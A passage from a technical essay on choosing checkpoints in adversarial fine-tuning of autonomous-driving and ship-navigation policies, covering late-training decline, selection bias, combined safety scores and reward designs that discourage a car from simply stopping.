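Spacing out the checkpoints saves more simulations. With about 100 test cases per scenario type, testing nine checkpoints takes about 900 simulations, compared with 500 for the fine-tuning itself. Testing after every epoch would take 50,000. But spaced checkpoints can't reveal a good policy that exists only between two of them.

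An upper bound on the search, for instance at epoch 300, could exclude policies that get worse late in training. Zhang and colleagues noticed the stopping after prolonged training, so a bound would suit the problem they describe. Without one, only the completion threshold can remove a late checkpoint that has learned to stop, and it would not remove a checkpoint that parks the car after covering 45 per cent of every route.

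ChatScene doesn't report when the stopping began, so it is hard to know where to put the bound. The bound has no effect if it is too late, but setting it too early discards useful training.

### A merging car and a ship that got worse

Schester and Ortiz (2024), in *A Systematic Study of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car to join a motorway from a ramp. The policy controlled only the acceleration, from −5 to 4 metres per second squared. The other cars kept a constant speed, changed speed at random or learned to avoid collisions themselves, so the traffic was not adversarial. The researchers saved the policy and ran a test routine every 25,000 episodes, where one episode is one attempt to merge.

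With two cars on the motorway, training lasted 2.5 million episodes, but the best policy came from episode 350,000. After that, the number of collisions swung between high and low. In a scene with more vehicles, the best policy came from episode 4.325 million out of 10 million. By about 7 million episodes, the policy always braked as hard as possible, whatever the situation.

Constant braking looks much like ChatScene's stopping strategy, but here the average reward fell as the policy settled into it. The penalty for a collision was at least 100,000 points and the reward for a successful merge was 1,000, so a large fall in reward almost certainly means more collisions. Schester and Ortiz conclude that the training had become stuck in a poor solution. Choosing the policy with the fewest collisions therefore helped to exclude the one that always braked. In a scene where a stopped car is safe,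 the same criterion would favour a policy that always brakes.

*JAXNAVISIM* (Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues, 2026) reports a late decline in a different setting, a simulator of shipping in the Singapore Strait. Every ten seconds, a policy steers a large cargo ship or tanker towards an anchorage or an exit, while the other ships repeat their recorded movements. The ship succeeds if it gets close enough to its destination, for example within 100 metres, before time runs out.

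For most of their results, Pham and colleagues took the last ten saved checkpoints of each training run and used the one that reached the most destinations. They also report what happens without any selection, using only the final checkpoint. The difference was largest for ReinFlow, a method that starts from a policy imitating recorded ships and fine-tunes it by trial and error in the simulator. The table gives its results in four anchorage regions, in per cent, averaged over three training runs:

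| Region | Arrivals, selected checkpoint | Arrivals, final checkpoint | Collision rate, selected checkpoint | Collision rate, final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEW | 92.5 | 81.5 | 21.3 | 37.8 |
| AESPA | 94.8 | 80.0 | 46.4 | 62.4 |
| AEPBC | 92.6 | 70.8 | 28.5 | 51.9 |
| AWW | 82.2 | 82.0 | 25.5 | 25.1 |

In the first three regions, seven of the nine ReinFlow runs got worse late in training. Arrivals fell by 3.7 points in AWW for QC-FQL, which learns from recorded data alone, and by at most 0.4 points for the remaining four methods. The small loss is only weak evidence that the main imitation method is stable, because its ten candidates all came from the last 5 per cent of training and had little time to diverge, while ReinFlow's were spread over most of its fine-tuning.

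The ReinFlow ships arrived less often and also crashed more, so choosing the lowest collision rate would have been a reasonable way to avoid the bad checkpoints. These runs are good evidence that fine-tuned policies can get worse late in training, but not that they learn to stop.

One result in the same comparison is closer to ChatScene's problem. In AESPA, the policies trained with PPO reached fewer than 1 per cent of their destinations. Their final checkpoints had a collision rate of 38 per cent, against 49 per cent for the checkpoints selected for arrivals. The rates varied widely between training runs, but anyone looking only at collisions would have judged the final checkpoints better.

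### Late decline in image classifiers

Researchers had already seen image classifiers become worse at resisting attacks late in adversarial training, which uses pictures with tiny changes chosen to make the classifier mislabel them. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained classifiers this way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. The error rate on attacked test pictures fell to 43.2 per cent shortly after the training switched to smaller updates at epoch 100, then rose to 51.4 per cent by the end.

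Performance on the attacked training pictures meanwhile kept improving, so Rice and colleagues call the effect robust overfitting. Keeping the earlier checkpoint matched the gains of nearly all the newer adversarial training methods of the time, so some of the field's apparent progress had come from the choice of when to stop training.

Later papers also report the effect. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that it is worse when the attacker may change the picture more. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports it with a newer optimiser, the procedure that updates the network. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares the best and last checkpoints and shows that the classifier still recognised the affected pictures when they were not attacked, but had lost its margin for error. The decline is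 not inevitable, since *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a reformulated training method whose last checkpoint performs about as well as its best.

Overfitted classifiers like these do worse on new pictures, so testing them on new pictures exposes the fault. But a car that has learned to stop will stop in new scenes too, and will usually still avoid a collision. Testing it in new scenes reveals the problem only if researchers also measure whether the car makes progress.

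### Ways of handling a late decline

The table applies several approaches to the invented fine-tuning run used earlier to compare completion thresholds.

| Approach | Selected epoch | Collision rate (%) | Route completion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene's rule | 400 | 4 | 44 |
| ChatScene's rule, with no checkpoints after epoch 300 | 300 | 6 | 71 |
| Last checkpoint | 500 | 0 | 11 |
| Average result of the last three checkpoints | None | 3.3 | 42 |
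| Stop when completion drops 10 points below its best, keep the best | 200 | 8 | 96 |

A fixed window is simple, and researchers can write it down in advance. It works well if the decline starts at a similar time in every run. In this example, an upper bound of 300 improves the result but still includes a checkpoint that has lost a quarter of its completion.

Always using the last checkpoint prevents choosing one that scored well by chance. But it also makes the result depend entirely on the length of training, and in this run it selects a policy that barely moves the car. The ReinFlow results show how poor a choice the last checkpoint can be even when stopping is not the problem.

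Averaging results over several late checkpoints gives a steadier estimate of final performance. Rice and colleagues reported their final error as an average over the last five epochs. But the average doesn't describe any single policy that a car could run, and it can hide a mix of good and stalled checkpoints.

Researchers can instead average the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, to get a single usable policy. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, studied a fast form of adversarial training for image classifiers in which robustness can collapse within one epoch. In one run, accuracy on attacked pictures fell from 45 to 0.5 per cent. When Pan tracked such a collapse closely, the accuracy of a network using a running average of the weights stayed at 44 to 46 per cent throughout.

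Pan turned this into a safeguard that returned training to the averaged weights whenever accuracy on attacked validation images fell too far below its best. On CIFAR-10, half of the runs collapsed without the safeguard and none did with it. The safeguard failed with the simplest training method because the weights drifted steadily in one direction and the average drifted with them. A driving policy that gradually drifted towards stopping could cause the same problem, but Pan did not test driving policies.

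Stopping training when route completion falls targets the driving problem most directly and gives the best result in the table, but noise can trigger it too early. Suppose two checkpoints each finish 90 per cent of routes in the long run and never move on the rest. If researchers test each on 40 independent scenes, the second has about a 9 per cent chance of appearing at least ten points worse. Comparing every new checkpoint with the best so far makes a false alarm more likely. Researchers could wait for two low results in a row, or, since fine-tuning for 500 simulations is short enough, finish the training and apply the rule afterwards.

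Completion can also fall because the car crashes more, so a fall in completion in crash-free runs would be a better trigger. This trigger would still miss a car that had learned to stop before the first test, since there would be no fall to detect, so a minimum completion level is also necessary.

### The best of nine looks better than it is

Taking the lowest of several noisy measurements gives a figure that is too low on average, even when every car drives properly. Suppose nine checkpoints are equally good, each with a true collision rate of 0.10, and researchers test each one in 100 runs. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is

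$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{100}} = 0.03$$

Some checkpoints will look better than 0.10 and some worse, and the rule picks the one that looks best. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the lowest of nine lies about 1.49 standard errors below the true value on average:

$$1.49 \times 0.03 \approx 0.045$$

The published collision rate would then be about 0.055, while the car's true rate is 0.10. With 40 runs per checkpoint, the number of test cases in ScenePilot, the gap between the two rates grows to 0.06–0.07.

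Independence is the worst case here. All the checkpoints normally face the same scenes, and a scene that is hard for one tends to be hard for the others. Neighbouring checkpoints also share most of what they have learned. If $\rho$ (rho) is the correlation between the errors of any two checkpoints, the bias becomes

$$1.49 \times 0.03 \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

A correlation of 0.5 reduces the bias to about 0.032, and a correlation of 0.8 to 0.020. The bias is smaller still when one checkpoint really is much better than the rest, because luck has less influence on the choice.

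Averaging over eight scenario types does not remove the bias. Ordinary chance errors go in both directions and partly cancel, but each of the eight entries is a minimum, so selection lowers all of them. The collision rate before fine-tuning does not have this bias, because it comes from a single policy that nobody selected this way.

None of this undermines ChatScene's main result, since a few percentage points hardly matter in a fall from 55.9 to 4.3 per cent. The bias also partly cancels when researchers compare methods using the same number of checkpoints and test runs. It matters more for small gaps, such as that between ChatScene's 4.3 per cent and ScenGE's 3.1.

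### Separate scenes for choosing and reporting

The usual remedy is to choose the checkpoint on validation scenes and report its performance on separate test scenes. The chosen checkpoint may still have done well on the validation scenes partly by luck, but that luck does not inflate the test result.

Rice and colleagues tried this with image classifiers, setting aside 1,000 training pictures and using them to choose a checkpoint. That checkpoint had an error rate of 46.9 per cent on attacked test pictures. The lowest error rate of any checkpoint on those test pictures was 46.7 per cent, so choosing without them raised the error by only 0.2 percentage points.

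ChatScene and ScenePilot both evaluate the checkpoints and report the best one, which Ruan and colleagues present as a way to obtain a "faithful estimate" of robustness. Neither paper describes separate validation scenes or specifies which scenes the researchers used to choose the checkpoint. If they used the two test routes, the published rates have the selection bias just described. Choosing on the training routes would avoid that bias in the test results, but could favour a policy that had only become good at familiar scenes.

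The ten routes for each scenario type could be divided into six for training, two for validation and two for testing. This would cut ChatScene's training scenes from 80 to 60 per type. Researchers could avoid this loss by validating on some of the many simulations that ChatScene runs and then discards. These scenes would be less dangerous than the chosen ones and would use familiar routes, but they would be new to the policy.

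Validation scenes help researchers avoid choosing a checkpoint that scored well by luck, but a policy that keeps the car stopped can achieve a low collision rate on any set of scenes. Whichever scenes they use, researchers therefore need to apply the completion threshold to the validation results, then publish both collision rate and completion on the test scenes.

### Choosing on October, reporting on November and December

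Pham and colleagues trained on ship movements from January to September 2024 and originally used October to December both to choose checkpoints and to report performance. To measure how much separating these two uses changes their results, they chose checkpoints on October alone in an appendix and reported performance on November and December. They recommend this split to other users of the simulator.

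Four of the methods build on an imitation policy that the researchers had also chosen with the test months, so changing the selection scenes for the methods alone would still have let information from those months reach the results. Selecting on October instead changed the imitation checkpoint in 8 of 12 cases. For those cases, the researchers retrained three of the methods and re-evaluated the fourth with the new checkpoint.

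They then compared the old and new choices on the same November and December episodes. Across 28 combinations of method and region, choosing with the test months raised the share of arrivals by an average of 0.19 percentage points, with differences ranging from −0.17 to 1.15. In the existing runs, the choice of checkpoint alone accounted for an average of 0.13 points. The ranking of two methods changed only where the gap between them was smaller than the variation between training runs.

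The small difference is reassuring for this benchmark, but not for ChatScene. The full ship test sets contain 2,454 to 7,600 episodes per region, so the standard error of an arrival rate is below one percentage point. With 100 runs and a collision rate of 0.10, the standard error is three points. Pham and colleagues also selected for arrivals, whereas selecting for collisions would bias the collision rate directly.

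Pham and colleagues also used October to choose a setting for their simulator's safety layer, a separate program that predicts where nearby ships are going and replaces the policy's action if it would lead to a collision. Before comparing the 11 possible settings, they decided to consider only those whose arrival rate in each of two regions was at most 0.5 percentage points below that of the policy without the safety layer. From these, they would choose the setting with the lowest average collision rate in the two regions.

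$$s^* = \arg\min_{s}\ \bar c_s \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_{s,r} \ge g_{0,r} - 0.005 \ \text{ for both regions } r$$

Here $\bar c_s$ is the average collision rate with setting $s$, $g_{s,r}$ is the arrival rate with that setting in region $r$, and $g_{0,r}$ is the arrival rate there without the safety layer. Nine settings qualified. The selected setting had an average collision rate of 0.58 per cent in October, while the setting used in the paper's main results came last of the nine, at 2.06 per cent.

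On the November and December episodes, the winning setting cut the collision rate from 20–46 per cent, depending on the region, to below 1 per cent, and raised arrivals by 1.0 to 7.4 points. The rule has the same form as ChatScene's but is much stricter. It allows almost no loss of task performance, whereas a driving policy could lose more than half of its route completion and still pass a threshold of 0.3.

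Even this rule does not require realistic movement. The winning setting places no special limits on how fast a ship may turn or change speed when the safety layer takes over. Real tankers cannot stop or turn quickly, so part of the advantage may come from manoeuvres that no real ship could perform. Adding a requirement for realistic movement might have led to a different choice of setting.

Pham and colleagues used this rule for the safety layer and chose checkpoints by arrivals. A driving study could apply the rule to checkpoints by comparing each one's completion in ordinary traffic with that of the policy before fine-tuning.

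### Random seeds

A random seed sets the random parts of a training run, such as the network's starting weights and the order of the scenes. Two runs with identical settings but different seeds can produce policies that perform very differently. Schester and Ortiz show two such runs whose average rewards clearly diverged. In the ship simulator, PPO's arrival rate in AEW averaged 34 per cent over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 47 points. A spread that large requires some runs to have mostly succeeded and others to have almost completely failed.

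This is a reason not to base the upper bound of the checkpoint window on a single run. A bound of epoch 300 may work for a run that starts to stall at epoch 350 but not for one that starts to stall at 250. Researchers could set the bound using a few preliminary seeds, then discard those runs and report new ones.

Choosing the best seed creates the same bias as choosing the best checkpoint. Three seeds with nine checkpoints each give 27 candidates. If all were equally good and their errors were independent, the lowest measured rate would be about two standard errors too low, or 0.06 in the earlier example. It is fairer to select one checkpoint per seed on validation scenes, test each one, and report the average and the spread. Repeating ChatScene's 40 fine-tuning runs with three seeds would take 120 runs, or 60,000 training simulations.

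The number of seeds that produce a policy that learns to stop also matters. An average completion of 80 per cent could come from four policies that finish every route and a fifth that never leaves the start. Publishing the result for each seed would make that visible.

### Adversaries the policy has not met

New scenes from the same generator may contain the same few tricks. ChatScene and ScenePilot reduce this problem by pooling test scenes from several generators. But if researchers also choose the checkpoint on that pool, they tune the choice to all of those generators. A stricter design would choose the checkpoint on scenes from some generators and report results on scenes from another that was not used for training or selection.

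During the collapse that Pan studied in image classifiers, accuracy against a weak three-step attack rose to 86 per cent while accuracy against a stronger ten-step attack fell sharply. Choosing checkpoints by accuracy against the weak attack would have favoured the broken classifier. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* therefore recommends choosing by accuracy against several kinds of attack together.

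The most demanding test of a driving policy is an adversary trained against the selected checkpoint. Fixed scenes show whether fine-tuning repaired the old policy's weaknesses, but training a new adversary can also expose weaknesses that fine-tuning created. Kuutti and colleagues tested their car-following policies this way. ScenePilot trains its adversary for 3,000 runs on every route, so researchers might reserve this test for the one checkpoint they have already chosen. They would still need to record completion, because some adversaries cannot affect a car that never comes near them.

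Conditions other than traffic can change too. When Pham and colleagues added random errors of about 10 metres to the observed positions of nearby ships, the safety layer from their main results lost about 94 per cent of its benefit. With errors of 25 metres or more, ships with the safety layer collided more often than ships without it. Choosing on one month and testing on the next would not have revealed this weakness, because the recorded positions were equally clean in both months.

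## Combined scores, trade-off curves and training that discourages stopping

A completion threshold removes the checkpoints with the lowest completion rates, and the rest are then ranked by collisions alone. A single score that counts both progress and collisions might make the threshold unnecessary. One way to test such a score is to calculate it for a car that never moves.

### SafeBench's overall score

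SafeBench already has a combined score. Each of its ten measures becomes a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is best, and the overall score is the weighted sum:

$$OS = \sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i\, g(m_i)$$

Here $m_i$ is the measured value, $g$ divides it by a fixed maximum (and subtracts the result from 1 if lower is better), and $w_i$ is the weight. The table shows the weights from Xu and colleagues' appendix, and what a car would score if it stood still for the whole run and nothing hit it.

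| Measure | Weight | Motionless car |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| Running red lights | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Running stop signs | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Distance driven off the road | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Staying close to the route | 0.050 | 0 or 0.050 |
| Route completion | 0.050 | 0 |
| Time to complete the route | 0.050 | 0 or 0.050 |
| Acceleration, turning speed and lane departures | 0.020 each | 0.060 |
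| **Total** | **1.002** | **0.852 to 0.952** |

The last column is calculated from the weights, and neither SafeBench nor ChatScene publishes a score for a motionless car. Two entries depend on how the software handles such a car. A car parked on its route is at zero distance from it, so it should earn the full 0.050 for staying close. The time measure averages only over completed routes, so it is undefined for a car that completes none. If the software records zero seconds, the car earns the full score for time. The most likely totals are therefore about 0.90 and 0.95.

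Zhang and colleagues state that they use the same weights, and their published figures support this. They break down the three ready-trained policies' results for each of the five scene generation methods, and applying the weights to those breakdowns reproduces all five overall scores to within 0.002.

After fine-tuning on ChatScene's scenes, the average overall score was 0.905, which falls inside the range for a motionless car. This does not show that ChatScene's car had stopped, because the selection rule required more than 30 per cent route completion and a car that drives normally could score about the same. For example, a policy would score between 0.89 and 0.90 if it crashed in only 4.3 per cent of runs, covered 98 per cent of the route, and matched the three policies before fine-tuning on red lights, comfort and the other measures.

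With these weights, the high overall scores in ChatScene and ScenePilot are very weak evidence that the selected policies kept driving. Even ScenePilot's policies with no collisions, at 0.918 to 0.948, scored no higher than a motionless car could.

This is because collisions weigh ten times as much as route completion, so a policy breaks even if it gives up ten percentage points of completion to avoid one percentage point of collisions. Suppose a car obeys every rule, drives perfectly smoothly and finishes in 17 seconds, and any crashes happen halfway along the route. It scores lower than a motionless car if it crashes in more than about 7 per cent of runs, or 16 per cent if the motionless car gets no credit for time.

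Something similar happened in SafeBench's own tests. The PPO policy with a bird's-eye map had the highest overall score of any combination, 0.679. It crashed in 41.6 per cent of runs, against 78.2 per cent for the SAC policy with the same map. Crashing less should have taken it further, yet its route completion was about 10 per cent lower. Compared with SAC, PPO gained 0.18 points for its lower collision rate and lost at most 0.005 for its lower route completion. In ordinary traffic SAC scored higher, at 0.840 against 0.731 for PPO.

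### Multiplying instead of adding

If a score adds its parts, full marks for avoiding collisions can make up for making no progress on the route, whereas multiplying the parts gives a score of zero when route completion is zero. The table applies both methods to the invented fine-tuning run used earlier to compare thresholds. The sum uses SafeBench's weights for collisions and route completion and leaves out the other eight measures. The product is the share of runs without a collision times route completion.

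| Epoch | Collision rate (%) | Route completion (%) | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 16 | 92 | 0.462 | 0.77 |
| 200 | 8 | 96 | 0.503 | 0.88 |
| 300 | 6 | 71 | 0.501 | 0.67 |
| 400 | 4 | 44 | 0.497 | 0.42 |
| 500 | 0 | 11 | 0.501 | 0.11 |

Epoch 200 scores higher in both columns. Its lead is large under the product, but under the sum it is only 0.002 ahead of a car that barely leaves the start. The missing measures could easily reverse the order under the sum. Before fine-tuning, running red lights and stop signs lowered the three policies' scores by 0.03 to 0.05 points, and a car that halts early avoids most of that loss.

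CARLA's standard driving score is a product of this kind. As *CaRL* describes it, the score multiplies route completion by a penalty factor that shrinks with every infraction, so a car that never moves gets zero.

The score in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded drives, combines the two methods. It is a weighted average of progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort, and an at-fault collision sets it to zero. The standard weights are 5, 5, 4 and 2, so the average alone would give a motionless car 11/16, or 0.69. nuPlan prevents this with a progress gate, which sets the score to zero if the car covers less than 20 per cent of the distance the human driver covered. A car that barely passes the gate still gets 0.75 if everything else is perfect. The gate resembles ChatScene's threshold, but it applies to each run instead of to an average.

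NAVSIM scores a plan for the next four seconds of a recorded scene. In the original version, the score is zero if the plan leads to an at-fault collision or leaves the drivable area, but progress is only one part of a weighted average, which gives progress a weight of 5, time to collision 5 and comfort 2. A plan to stay put can therefore score 7/12, or 0.58. A later version adds more terms but keeps progress inside the average.

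### What a product hides

A score that multiplies measures together can be the same for very different drivers. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained two policies by self-play, in which copies of the same policy drive among each other. One policy used a simple network called Deep Sets and the other used a transformer. The table shows their results on two sets of CARLA routes.

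| Routes | Policy | Driving score | Route completion (%) | Penalty factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 | Deep Sets | 30 | 56 | 0.60 |
| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 | Transformer | 29 | 84 | 0.41 |
| LAV | Deep Sets | 27 | 52 | 0.62 |
| LAV | Transformer | 17 | 80 | 0.34 |

On the Leaderboard routes, the driving scores are nearly equal, but the Deep Sets policy got stuck about four times as often and hit other vehicles at a much higher rate. The transformer lost points mainly at red lights. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 of its red-light violations and attributed about 84 per cent to a difference in the rules: CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the stop line but not yet fully entered the junction when the light turns red. In the other 16 per cent, the car drove around the stop line in the oncoming lane. On the LAV routes, the driving score is clearly higher for the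 policy that covered less distance and hit more vehicles.

Part of this comes from the way penalties build up with distance. Suppose a policy commits $n$ infractions on a full route, evenly spread, and each one multiplies its score by 0.7. If it parks after a share $x$ of the route, its score is

$$S(x) = x \times 0.7^{\,nx}$$

A policy that would commit five infractions over a full route scores 0.17 if it finishes and 0.21 if it parks after 56 per cent. Parking early raises the score whenever a policy would commit more than about 2.8 infractions on the full route. A product score therefore gives no credit to a car that never sets off, but a poor driver can still score higher by stopping partway. A gentler penalty, such as dividing by one plus half the number of infractions, would remove that advantage because the score would always rise with distance.

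Infractions have less time to build up on SafeBench's short routes, which contain one main danger each. Multiplying route completion by the share of collision-free runs would probably work better there than the present overall score, as long as researchers also publish both numbers.

### Trade-off curves

Researchers can also keep the measures separate and plot each checkpoint's collision rate against its route completion. One checkpoint dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The checkpoints that no other checkpoint dominates form the trade-off curve, also called the Pareto frontier.

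In the invented run, epoch 200 dominates epoch 150, with fewer collisions and higher completion. The other four checkpoints are all on the trade-off curve. Epoch 500 is on it because no checkpoint can have a collision rate below zero. A policy that stops the car will nearly always be on the curve for the same reason, so being on the curve doesn't prove that a policy drives well.

The curve is useful because it shows how much completion is lost with each reduction in collisions. Moving from epoch 200 to epoch 300 avoids two crashes per 100 runs but lowers completion by 25 points. Moving on to epoch 400 avoids two more and lowers completion by another 27. Few people would accept either trade, but a table with only the selected checkpoint's collision rate would not show that one had been made.

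*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports checkpoints this way, with different measures. Its method, NOMAD, takes a policy that imitates drivers in one city and retrains it by self-play on the map of another. In the main experiment, a policy from Boston learned to drive in Singapore. The paper plots each checkpoint's success rate, which is how often the car gets close enough to its goal in time, against a realism score that compares the car's movements with those of human drivers.

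Before retraining, the policy succeeded in 42 per cent of scenes and had a realism score of 0.680. The checkpoints on NOMAD's curve ranged from 87.3 per cent success with a realism score of 0.770 to 94.3 per cent with 0.757. Because the seven-point gain in success lowered realism by only 0.013, Wang and colleagues conclude that a user can take the checkpoint with the highest success rate. The user then doesn't need to measure realism, which requires recordings of human drivers in the new city. Someone choosing between a checkpoint with 8 per cent collisions and 96 per cent completion and one with 4 per cent collisions and 44 per cent completion would face a much steeper trade-off, and could see it only if both rates were reported.

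The paper also breaks down the failures, which shows how much a collision rate can leave out. After retraining, 7.7 per cent of runs failed. Only 0.7 per cent of all runs involved a collision and 0.9 per cent involved leaving the road, with some overlap. In another 6.5 per cent, the car ran out of time without doing either. The paper does not distinguish cars that were slow from cars that had stopped.

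A trade-off curve has the same selection bias as a single lowest score, because checkpoints that scored well by luck are more likely to end up on it. Wang and colleagues therefore also check their curve on held-out scenes. Anyone deploying a car still has to pick one point, but the curve lets readers with different priorities choose for themselves.

### Rewarding only completion

Changes to training could make stopped checkpoints rarer in the first place. *CaRL* replaces the usual sum of many reward terms with route completion alone:

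$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod p_t - T$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route the car covers in that step, so a full route is worth 100 points. Each $p_t$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the reward for a minor fault such as speeding. A collision ends the run and deducts a further $T = 1$. A stationary car gets no reward, even if it commits no faults, because its $RC_t$ is 0.

The paper compares this reward with the one used for Roach, an earlier driving policy. Roach's reward adds up terms for speed, position and direction. It rewards a car for being stopped at a red light, and some policies learned to wait through the green light for the next red one. The table shows CARLA driving scores for two batch sizes (the number of steps of experience used for each update).

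| Reward | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach's sum of terms | 34 | 2 |
| Completion only | 21 | 38 |

With large batches, the policy trained on Roach's reward did not drive at all on many routes but still earned points for position and direction. The completion reward did better only with larger batches. It did worse with small ones, probably because it gives the policy less guidance on how to drive. Training on 300 million steps with even larger batches raised the driving score to 64 and route completion to 82 per cent.

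The same completion reward probably would not have prevented the stopping in ChatScene. With 70 per cent of the route ahead, the stopping inequality gives a limit of 70/71, so stopping gives a higher expected reward than driving on only if the chance of a crash is above 98.6 per cent. SafeBench's reward, which gives points for speed, already has a limit of about 98 per cent. A completion reward removes points that a car can earn while parked, but SafeBench offers very few of those. If the critic underestimates the value of driving on because crashes fill so much of each training batch, a completion reward would not correct that.

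The results in *CaRL* come from PPO, and the paper warns that such a sparse reward may be harder to learn from with SAC, the algorithm ChatScene uses for fine-tuning. The traffic in *CaRL* was also not adversarial in the sense used here, because no adversary looked for the policy's weaknesses.

### Ending the run when the car stalls

*InDRiVE* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) ends a run in CARLA after the car has spent one minute below 1 km/h. The policy first explores without any driving reward, earning points for situations where its predictive models give different predictions, and then trains briefly on lane following or collision avoidance. After that, it completed 96 per cent of collision-avoidance runs in the town it had trained in and 95 per cent in a new one. Khanzada and Kwon did not test the policy without the stalling rule, so the rule's contribution to these results is unknown.

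A rough calculation suggests that it did little to change the policy's incentives. The simulator takes ten steps per second and the discount factor is 0.99, so a penalty that arrives 600 steps after the car decides to stop is multiplied by $0.99^{600}$, which reduces it to 0.2 per cent of its size. Even a large penalty would then have little effect on the decision. With a limit of ten seconds, the penalty would keep 37 per cent of its size, but a limit that short also penalises a car that waits properly for a slow pedestrian.

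Ending the run has a clearer effect on the data. At ten steps per second, 33 stationary runs of a minute each would replace everything in ChatScene's memory for ordinary driving, while it would take 200 runs of ten seconds each to do the same. The rule also produces a record of how often the car stalled, which researchers can use to help choose a checkpoint.

### Attacking the whole reward

Most adversaries search only for collisions. If an attack makes the ego vehicle freeze at an intersection, it counts as a failed attack and the adversary tries another, so the policy gets little practice at moving off again. ADV-0 instead selects traffic that lowers the policy's total reward, which includes progress. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* shows examples in which its attacks made the car stall at an intersection or leave its path without crashing.

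The comparison of ADV-0's frozen and learning generators described earlier also included CAT, whose attacks aim only for collisions:

| Training traffic | Crash rate (%) | Route completion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CAT | 27.9 | 67.6 |
| ADV-0, frozen generator | 25.8 | 68.3 |
| ADV-0, learning generator | 24.0 | 71.0 |

The comparison between CAT and the frozen version comes closest to isolating the effect of the choice of target. Aiming at the whole reward lowered the crash rate by 2.1 points and raised completion by 0.7, which is no more than the variation between training runs. The full method did better on both measures, so it did not reduce crashes by sacrificing progress. The paper does not measure whether the policies also stood still less often.

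### Constraints on the policy

Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue for the opposite target in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*. They say an adversary that attacks the whole reward may make the car slow or uncomfortable instead of causing crashes, so they reward theirs only for collisions. Unlike the others, their adversary slightly falsifies what the car observes and leaves the traffic unchanged.

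IGCARL protects the policy with two constraints during training. The first keeps the estimated collision risk of the policy's actions low when its observations are accurate. The second keeps the policy's actions nearly the same whether or not the adversary has falsified the observations. Each constraint has a multiplier, a penalty weight that rises while the policy violates the constraint and falls when it complies.

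Neither constraint requires the car to make progress. A car that always brakes has a low collision risk and acts the same whatever it observes, so it would satisfy both. The reward keeps the car moving by giving up to 1 point per step for speed, and it deducts 1 point for a crash.

Fan and colleagues tested the policies on an unprotected left turn. The table shows five of the seven methods under a medium-strength attack. FNI and DARRL are earlier methods for safe or robust driving. The "Neither" column is 100 per cent minus the success and collision rates.

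| Method | Collisions (%) | Successes (%) | Neither (%) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGCARL | 25.5 | 74.5 | 0 | 12.7 |
| DARRL | 42.75 | 57.25 | 0 | 12.7 |
| TD3 | 45.25 | 3.4 | 51.4 | 8.2 |
| FNI | 49.75 | 50.25 | 0 | 13.5 |
| SAC | 64.6 | 35.4 | 0 | 13.6 |

IGCARL had the fewest collisions and the most successes. All of its collision-free runs reached the target lane, so its low collision rate did not come from stopping. Under the strongest attack, it succeeded in 87 per cent of runs, against 68 per cent for DARRL. Without an attack, IGCARL and SAC both succeeded every time, though IGCARL drove about 4 per cent slower.

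The TD3 policy had a lower collision rate than FNI, but it completed the turn in only about one in thirty runs, while FNI did so in half. In more than half of its runs, the TD3 policy neither crashed nor arrived, and its average speed fell from 13.0 to 8.2 metres per second. It slowed down because its observations were falsified, not because it had learned to stop, but in both cases the collision rate makes a policy look better than it is.

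A constraint could also target stopping directly. Training could require the policy to keep, for example, 90 per cent of its original route completion in ordinary traffic:

$$\max_{\theta}\ J(\pi_\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar p(\pi_\theta) \ge 0.9\,\bar p_0$$

Here $J$ is the average return in adversarial traffic, $\bar p$ is the current route completion in ordinary traffic, and $\bar p_0$ is its value before fine-tuning. Whenever completion fell too low, the multiplier would increase the weight on progress. This would apply a completion threshold throughout training instead of only at the end. A policy that stops only in front of real hazards could still satisfy this constraint. Fan and colleagues did not test such a constraint.

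### Why selection still matters

Better training changes how often a policy stops, but researchers still have to choose among checkpoints that differ. Some policies trained on Roach's reward waited at green lights for part of their training but not later, so a checkpoint saved during that period would still have the problem. Even among NOMAD's checkpoints on the trade-off curve, success rates differed by seven points.

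Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest collision rate also makes any remaining stopping more common among the chosen checkpoints than among all checkpoints. In the earlier example of ten checkpoints, each had a one in ten chance of stalling, so 65 per cent of training runs contained a stalled checkpoint. If better training cut that chance to one in a hundred, about 10 per cent of runs would still contain one, or about four of the 40 fine-tuning runs in an experiment the size of ChatScene's.
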